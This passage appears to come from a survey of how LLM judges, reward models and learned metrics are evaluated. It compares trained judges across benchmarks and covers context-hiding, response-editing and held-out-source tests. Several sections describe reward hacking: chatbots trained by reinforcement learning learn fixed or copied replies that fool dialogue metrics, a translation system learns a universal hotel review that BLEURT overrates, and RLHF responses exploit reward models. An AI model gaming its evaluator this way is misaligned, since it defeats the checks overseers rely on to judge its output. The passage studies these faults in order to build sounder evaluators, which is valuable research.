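Later judges have more capable base models and are often trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison in *J1* with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained by DPO, is especially useful because both judges use the same base model and the same 22,000 synthetic training pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks, one of which (PPE) has two parts.

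| Benchmark | Untuned 8B | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Untuned 70B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
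| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

The small EvalPlanner gained 13.5 points on RewardBench but scored slightly below its own base model on JudgeBench and both parts of PPE. Testing on RewardBench alone would not have revealed this. J1 improved on the base model on every benchmark, at both sizes. However, the 70-billion-parameter EvalPlanner also transferred well, so reinforcement learning seems to matter most for small judges. Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose between versions of their model, so that row is less independent than the others.

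The large J1 model improved by 7.2 points at recognising correct answers but by only 0.4 at predicting human preferences. This difference is consistent with its training data, in which the poor responses were answers to the wrong question or wrong solutions to maths problems. Training on such pairs helps a judge learn to find errors, but the pairs contain little information about which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

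Reinforcement learning may also reduce dependence on format. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained judges on yes-or-no questions about one image, then asked them to choose between two images. On image safety, the judge trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did better in the familiar format, with an F1 of 89.49 against 85.22 for the judge trained by reinforcement learning. In the new format, the SFT judge fell to 49.40, below the untuned model's 73.07, while the reinforcement-learning judge reached 82.23. Prometheus failed in the same way as the SFT judge, but this experiment adds the untuned model as a control. The advantage may not come from reinforcement learning itself, because that judge also learned to reason before answering. On matching images to text, the reinforcement-learning judge beat the untuned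 model by only about 1 point.

Yu and colleagues addressed the format problem by varying the wording of the judging instructions in the training data and adding about one ordinary chat example for every four judgements. The resulting 32-billion-parameter judge did about as well on chat benchmarks as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the general chat model built on the same base, so it probably kept more of its general abilities than the early judges did. The judge scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the chat model. However, RewardBench was the only judging benchmark they used, and EvalPlanner's results show that a high score there can be a poor guide to performance on other benchmarks. They also tested the judge by training one of their own models with DPO on its verdicts, and the model improved more than it did with GPT-4o's verdicts.

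Broader comparisons are less favourable to specialised judges. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, ran eight existing ones on four benchmarks. None of them beat a general reasoning model, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on JudgeBench, RM-Bench or PPE, and the best led it by less than a point on RewardBench. JudgeLRM-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, scored below untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three of the four. Training by reinforcement learning is therefore no guarantee of transfer. (Scores from different papers aren't interchangeable. Llama-3.3-70B gets about 66% on PPE in *J1* and 42% in *JudgePanel*.)

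Qian and colleagues' own judge did better. It has 14 billion parameters and was trained first on about 8,500 written discussions in which several models debated which of two responses was better, and then with reinforcement learning. It led the other models on all four benchmarks, with 74.45% on JudgeBench against 67.08% for DeepSeek-R1, although its training questions all came from the Chatbot Arena website. Some of the lead may come from its base model, Qwen3-14B, and not from the training, because Qwen3-14B is newer than most of the others and the main comparison doesn't include an untuned version.

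Feng and colleagues compared fine-tuned judges with their base models on consistency, not accuracy. They had each judge compare pairs of answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured how often its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Five of the six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than their base models. Skywork-Critic, for example, changed its verdict in 44.0% of cases, compared with 57.3% for untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, which did so in 75.7% of cases, compared with 68.7% for its base model. Greater consistency is desirable, but it doesn't show that a judge is more accurate, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

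Developers can also adapt a judge to each new use. Qian and colleagues did this with 200 to 500 labelled examples per benchmark, training only a small number of added parameters to preserve what the judge had already learned. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on JudgeBench, 2.5 on RM-Bench, 2.0 on RewardBench and 1.1 on PPE. The examples came from datasets related to each benchmark, so the gains show that a judge can adapt with little data to a domain its developers know in advance.

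## Tests that reveal what an evaluator has learned

Relevance, length and one group of annotators' style can each predict human ratings on a given set of responses, so a high correlation with those ratings doesn't show which of them an evaluator relies on. To find out, researchers can hide the context, edit the response, train a system to get high scores, or keep a whole source of data out of training, and then check whether the evaluator's scores change as they should.

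### Hiding the context

A reply's relevance depends on what it replies to, so a model that sees only the replies should be unable to tell relevant ones from irrelevant ones. If it does much better than chance, the wording or length of the replies predicts the label.

Researchers can train a new model on the responses alone, which shows whether the data contain a shortcut but not whether a particular evaluator uses it. They can also replace the context given to a finished evaluator with a generic one. If its scores then agree with human ratings as well as before, the evaluator was making little use of the context.

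Human-rated benchmarks can also contain such shortcuts. At WMT, for instance, a translation metric ranked well without seeing the source or a reference.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested finished reward models and judges on 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Across the prompts, it correlated each model's average score for the four responses with the average human rating. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts. They fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." replaced every prompt, so the models had been using the prompts.

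However, the scores still differed a lot between responses to different prompts. With the real prompts, 45% to 65% of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts, compared with 26% for the human ratings. For two closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed instruction changed this share by less than 6 percentage points. With the prompt hidden, these differences must come from the responses themselves, perhaps their subject or format, and they were almost unrelated to helpfulness.

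A generic instruction is an unusual input, which may explain part of the change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also pair responses with wrong prompts, including ones on similar subjects. The similar prompts are a harder test because an evaluator that only matches topics can reject a random prompt but not a related one.

One way to test a dialogue metric's training data is to check whether a model can spot the negatives from the replies alone. Random negatives pass this test because the model can't spot them, but a metric trained on them can still learn merely to match topics. Penalising wrong prompts heavily doesn't prove that an evaluator is good either. Of nine models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared, the one that penalised wrong prompts most was not the best at selecting helpful responses.

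### Editing the response

Researchers can test whether an evaluator is sensitive to word order, grammar or missing information by making small edits to a response they know to be good. An edit that ruins the response should lower its score a lot, while an edit that keeps the meaning should hardly change the score.

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues edited Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average:

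| Edit | Correlation with ADEM's original scores | Edited reply scores higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove punctuation | 0.55 | 64.41 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.79 | 68.03 |
| Repeat random words | 0.91 | 37.57 |
| Reverse the word order | 0.52 | 48.66 |
| Use "fantastic! how are you?" instead | 0.34 | 86.93 |

Removing punctuation makes little difference to readers, who gave 150 such replies an average score of 4.83, but it changed ADEM's scores much more than repeating random words did. Reversing a reply raised its ADEM score about as often as it lowered it. One stock reply scored higher than the real one in 87% of conversations, and repeating the context scored 3.03 on average, compared with 2.75 for the real replies. Many of these differences are tiny because ADEM's scores are so close together, but a metric that barely separates good replies from nonsense is not much use.

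*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* reports similar edits to relevant replies from DailyDialog++. These are the percentages that three evaluators, all trained with random negatives, still accepted:

| Edit | DEB | RUBER-Large | BERT+DNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 81.7 | 93.5 |
| Reverse the word order | 60.0 | 70.3 | 80.4 |
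| Keep only the nouns | 60.1 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
| Remove very common words | 85.8 | 73.6 | 29.3 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 81.2 | 70.8 | 91.1 |

All three accepted most of the reversed replies. Random negatives are well-formed sentences, so this training included no examples that penalise a scrambled one.

The table also shows that BERT+DNN rejected every reply that consisted only of nouns, but it rejected 71% of replies that had merely lost words like "the" and "of", so it may have been reacting to the absence of common words and not to the loss of meaning. It accepted 91.1% of replies in which words had been replaced with synonyms, close to its rate for the original replies. Synonyms should preserve the meaning, but automatic replacement sometimes spoils a reply, so such a rate can hide a failure to tell which edits did damage. When people rated the edited replies, BERT+DNN's scores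 had a correlation of −0.02 with their ratings, while DEB's had a correlation of 0.68.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that damages a set of human-written texts and fails a metric if its average score does not drop. The researchers also increase the damage step by step, and the score should keep falling.

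Many metrics failed when the end of the text was missing. One of them, a version of COMET that uses no reference, also failed when the response was just a copy of the source. UniEval is a trained evaluator that scores a summary by answering yes-or-no questions about it. It gave human summaries an average of 0.864, but gave 0.905 to a text that contained no summary, only the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant one.

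These results depend on the data as well as the metric. Every metric passed the truncation test on WMT translations, where the two human versions of a sentence differ by only a few words and a missing ending is easy to spot. He et al. also warn against using the tests to rank metrics. Passing shows only that a metric lacks the specific faults it was tested for. BLEU, for example, passed all their translation tests, although newer metrics agree better with human ratings.

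Rules can shuffle words or cut sentences but are poor at producing subtle errors of meaning. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) instead uses language models to damage texts at six levels of severity, from 0 to 5. The test relies on the model to make each level worse than the one below it, and the paper acknowledges that neighbouring levels can overlap.

### Rewriting both responses in a pair

An edit meant to be harmless, such as putting ten quotation marks around an answer, can still make a response slightly worse, so a lower score may be fair. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by editing both responses in a pair. Each may lose a little quality, but the better one should still score higher. The paper applied 28 kinds of rewriting, including paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant web addresses, to pairs from RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models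 of the time.

Accuracy fell for every kind of model, in some cases to below chance. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites. So the original benchmark overstated how good the models were and may also have ranked them wrongly.

The maths problems contained a particularly clear shortcut. In every pair, the correct solution put its final answer in a box, and the wrong one put it under a heading. A program that only looked for the box would have scored 100% without reading the problem. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The box-finding program would have scored 0%, so the model relied on the format for some pairs but could judge many others without it. A response-only baseline would have revealed the shortcut in the data, but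 not how much the model depended on it.

Wu and colleagues also tried to train a sturdier reward model. For each response y with human score s, they generated a paraphrase ỹ and minimised

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where x is the prompt, R the reward model and α a constant, usually 10. The added term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, this roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by rewriting, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But about half of that improvement came from a lower starting point. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the rewritten ones rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions the new model had a smaller drop and was still less accurate after rewriting, at 73.1% against 75.3%. A small drop is worth having only if the accuracy that remains is high.

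The training helped with rewrites unlike paraphrases, such as adding distracting text around the prompt. When another language model compared answers selected by the two reward models, the more robust model's selections won up to 59% of the time.

### Training a system to raise the score

An automatic search can find faults that nobody expected, whereas researchers have to think of each edit in advance. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues trained the chatbot Blenderbot by reinforcement learning, using a metric's score as the reward. The chatbot replied to a context, the metric scored the reply, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. If the metric is sound, the replies should get better. The researchers tested six metrics on three corpora, ran each combination ten times and kept the highest-scoring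 run for each.

In all 18 combinations, the chatbot settled on a strategy that ignored the conversation or repeated words from it. The researchers classed 13 of these strategies as a fixed reply, though in four of the 13 the most common reply made up less than half of the output. In three combinations the chatbot copied the context, and in two it put words from the context into a template. The table compares some of these strategies with human replies and gives each metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings of ordinary responses.

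| Corpus | Metric | Correlation | Learned strategy | Its score | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | USR, retrieval part | 0.561 | Copying | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| DailyDialog | MaUdE | 0.211 | Fixed reply | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| DailyDialog | USR Full | 0.559 | Template | 7.091 | 7.904 |
| PersonaChat | USR, retrieval part | 0.605 | Fixed reply | 0.977 | 0.927 |
| PersonaChat | ATT | −0.099 | Fixed reply | 0.813 | 0.0024 |
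| PersonaChat | MaUdE | 0.357 | Fixed reply | 0.933 | 0.951 |
| PersonaChat | USR Full | 0.585 | Copying | 7.542 | 7.512 |

The learned strategy outscored human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. MaUdE's fixed reply on DailyDialog, which ends by asking what kind of car the other speaker got, scored 0.99 in a business conversation about whether a manager had an answer yet.

ATT, a metric trained to tell human replies from machine-written ones, has the most dramatic numbers, with a fixed reply of swear words and punctuation scoring over 300 times as high as human replies. But ATT's scores had a slightly negative correlation with human ratings on PersonaChat, so an ordinary meta-evaluation would already have ruled it out there. USR's retrieval part is the more worrying case. Its correlation of 0.561 on DailyDialog was the highest of the six metrics, yet a chatbot could get an almost perfect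 score by copying. (The metric learned from random negatives, which rarely penalise copying.)

USR Full scores plain copies of the context far above human replies, at 9.429 on DailyDialog and 8.933 on PersonaChat. Deriu and colleagues report these scores but describe the metric as more resistant. The copying strategy that reinforcement learning found, which added the chatbot's own text to the context, beat human replies on PersonaChat by only 0.03, though they call the margin significant. Reinforcement learning had missed the better strategy, so its failure to exploit a metric is weak evidence that the metric is sound.

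Another reason for caution is that reinforcement learning tends to converge on one simple behaviour, which may partly explain why fixed replies were so common. People also did not rate the learned replies, and a few of the fixed ones, such as asking about someone's spare time, would be acceptable in many conversations. Finally, the paper lists identical scores for human replies and a retrieval system on five of the six metrics for DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, so some of the human scores may be a copying error.

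### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, applied the same idea to translation. They trained translation systems in the usual way, then trained them further to increase one metric's score while tracking the others. For each source sentence, the system generated 12 translations, and training made the best-scoring ones more likely. If the chosen metric's score rises while all the other scores fall sharply, that metric probably has a fault that the others lack.

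When an English-to-German translation system was trained to raise its BLEURT score, that score rose by 15%, but BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned strongly negative. The system had learned to translate many different sentences as the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was the letter "a".

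The review probably comes from training data. The WMT14 corpus that Yan and colleagues used for their English–German systems contains many similar hotel reviews, which makes such sentences easy for a system to produce. They suggest that BLEURT scores these sentences highly because its training data also come partly from translation corpora. This is a plausible guess, but they did not test it by retraining BLEURT without hotel reviews. The fault also depended on the language, since BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English.

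Training on the average of BLEURT and another metric prevented the collapse, even when the other metric was COMET, which is also trained on human scores. A hotel review with a high BLEURT score got a low COMET score, so the model no longer gained by producing it. But averaging works only if the metrics have different faults. Yan and colleagues point out that the test has the same limit. If every metric overrated the hotel review, all the scores would rise together and the training would look successful.

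### Metrics that choose translations

A metric can distort results without any training. Many translation systems now use minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which generates several candidates, scores each one with a metric using the others as references, and picks the one with the best average score. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *metric interference* for improving a system with a metric and then evaluating it with the same metric or a related one.

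They had a 7-billion-parameter translation model write 20 candidates for each sentence and let different metrics choose. These are the average scores for English to Chinese, with the model's single most direct translation (greedy decoding) as the baseline:

| Choice made by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
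| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the translations it had chosen. COMET and BLEURT scores each rose by more than a point on the metric's own choices and fell slightly on the other's. COMETKiwi scores rose in both cases, which could mean that the translations really improved or that COMETKiwi shares some of the other two metrics' faults. The fall in chrF scores doesn't show which explanation is right, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

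Human ratings from WMT 2024 show that the risk is real. Automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2, a system that used COMET to choose its translations, first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

Pombal and colleagues found that the usual advice, to evaluate with a different metric from the one used for choosing, did not help with Tower-v2. On pairs of systems that included it, COMET had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828, while xCOMET and MetricX had 0.820 and 0.822. They also propose using several other metrics to predict what COMET's score would have been without interference. This correction helped little in the main test, giving 0.828 again on all pairs, and 0.685 on pairs of strong systems compared with COMET's 0.678.

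Interference was milder when a metric only filtered the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models, each on 80,000 examples that a metric had picked from 10 million. Each metric still favoured the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics also scored the models trained on filtered data above one trained on a random sample.

### Do extreme inputs matter?

Many of these tests use outputs that real systems don't produce, such as reversed sentences or a hotel review given in answer to every question. If researchers use a metric only to compare finished systems, failures on these tests mostly don't matter, because a fault that no system's output triggers cannot change the ranking.

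A fault in an evaluator can be too rare to affect a correlation measured on 500 responses, yet become common in the output when the evaluator's score is used to select responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has an oddity that makes the evaluator give it the top score whatever its quality. Someone who reads a system's outputs will rarely see such a response. But if the system generates 64 responses and returns the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them has the oddity is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. With 1,000 candidates, it is 63%.

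Ordinary inputs can also expose an evaluator's errors. For each conversation, Sai and colleagues searched 470,000 ordinary, human-written tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest. ADEM's average score rose from 2.75 to 3.93, but people gave a sample of these replies an average of 1.9 out of 5.

The objection is weakest when the score trains a system, because training can move the outputs away from anything the evaluator has seen. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared the internal vectors of responses before and after reinforcement learning. Responses that had exploited the reward model lay much farther from the original ones, by Mahalanobis distance, than normal responses did after the same training. (GPT-4 decided which responses were exploiting the reward.)

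Mild selection can still work well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to keep the best 30% of the HelpSteer responses. The selected sets had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice and 3.73 for the best possible one, so the models achieved 41% to 56% of the possible gain. Models that ranked answers to the same prompt more accurately did not always select better sets. Of three training methods they compared on small models, the one that ranked such answers most accurately selected a worse set than one of the others, because it had not learned to compare answers to different prompts. An evaluator should therefore be tested on a task that resembles its intended use.

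### Holding out a whole source

A random split of the data can't reveal whether an evaluator depends on a domain, a generator or a method of making negatives, so researchers have to remove a whole source from training and test on it. They also have to control for the smaller training set. For this reason, when Lowe and colleagues left one generator's responses out of ADEM's training data, they also trained a version with a random quarter of the data removed.

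Removing one source still leaves a problem, because the new source may simply be harder to judge. A grid separates the two explanations. Suppose that developers have dialogue data from small talk, technical support and travel booking. They train three copies of an evaluator, one per domain, with the same number of examples and the same kind of negatives. They then test each copy on 500 human-rated responses from each domain, written by generators that appear in none of the training data. They add two further rows, one for evaluators trained on the other two domains together (again with the same number of examples) and one for a simple method with no training. These are invented correlations with human ratings:

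| Trained on | Tested on small talk | Tested on support | Tested on travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Support | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.33 |
| Travel | 0.33 | 0.22 | **0.46** |
| The other two domains | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| No training | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The diagonal, in bold, shows the figures that developers usually publish. In the top row, the small-talk evaluator drops from 0.50 on small talk to 0.20 on support. Its training probably accounts for only part of this drop, because support also has the lowest figure in the rows for the travel evaluator and the untrained method, and even the evaluator trained on support reaches only 0.40 there. In the support column, where the test is the same for every evaluator, training on small talk instead of support lowers the figure by 0.20.

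For any two domains, the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the off-diagonal cells measures how much evaluators gain from training on the domain they are tested on. For small talk and support, the gain is (0.50 + 0.40)/2 − (0.20 + 0.30)/2, or 0.20. The subtraction cancels the effect of one test set being harder for every evaluator, and of one training set being better for every test. The study of fine-tuned judges used the same logic to separate the effect of unfamiliar generators from that of harder responses.

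The fourth row is the best guide for someone with a new domain and no ratings. On small talk, training on the other domains raises the correlation by 0.22 over the untrained method, which is 63% of the 0.35 gain from in-domain training. If the off-diagonal cells were no higher than the bottom row, the evaluator would have learned nothing transferable, and if they were lower, training would have made it worse in other domains. With 500 responses, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between 0.34 and 0.33 is too small to interpret. Developers should repeat the training with several random seeds before trusting even the larger gaps.

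An evaluator can score highly in every domain tested and still rely on a shortcut that works in all of them, such as a preference for short replies. Only an edit that changes a reply's length without changing its quality would expose the shortcut.

The same design works for generators and negatives. Testing every combination of three domains, three generators and three kinds of negatives would take 27 evaluators and 729 cells. Varying one factor at a time from a common starting point takes only seven evaluators, though it can miss a fault that appears only in one combination. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) describes a small version for reward models that changes the prompts, the responses or both. A grid of negatives, like the one for DEB, also needs a column of human-rated output from real systems, because accuracy on constructed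 negatives poorly predicts agreement with human ratings.

A test that holds out a generator should also hold out other models from the same family. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how reward models built on different base models rank responses from eight language models. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or its family, slightly but significantly higher than other reward models did.

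He and colleagues found a much stronger effect in summarisation. They fine-tuned four models (two sizes each of BART and T5) to write summaries, then used each as an evaluator that scores a summary by how probable the model finds it. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Evaluator | Score for its own summaries | Best score for another model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.361 (BART-large) |
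| BART-large | −0.278 | −0.357 (BART-base) |
| T5-small | −0.227 | −0.359 (BART-base) |
| T5-base | −0.226 | −0.331 (T5-small) |

The diagonal of the full grid shows the score each evaluator gives its own summaries. These are average scores rather than measures of agreement with people, so a strong diagonal is a bad sign here. Each of the four evaluators ranks its own summaries first, so at most one of them can be right about which summaries are best.
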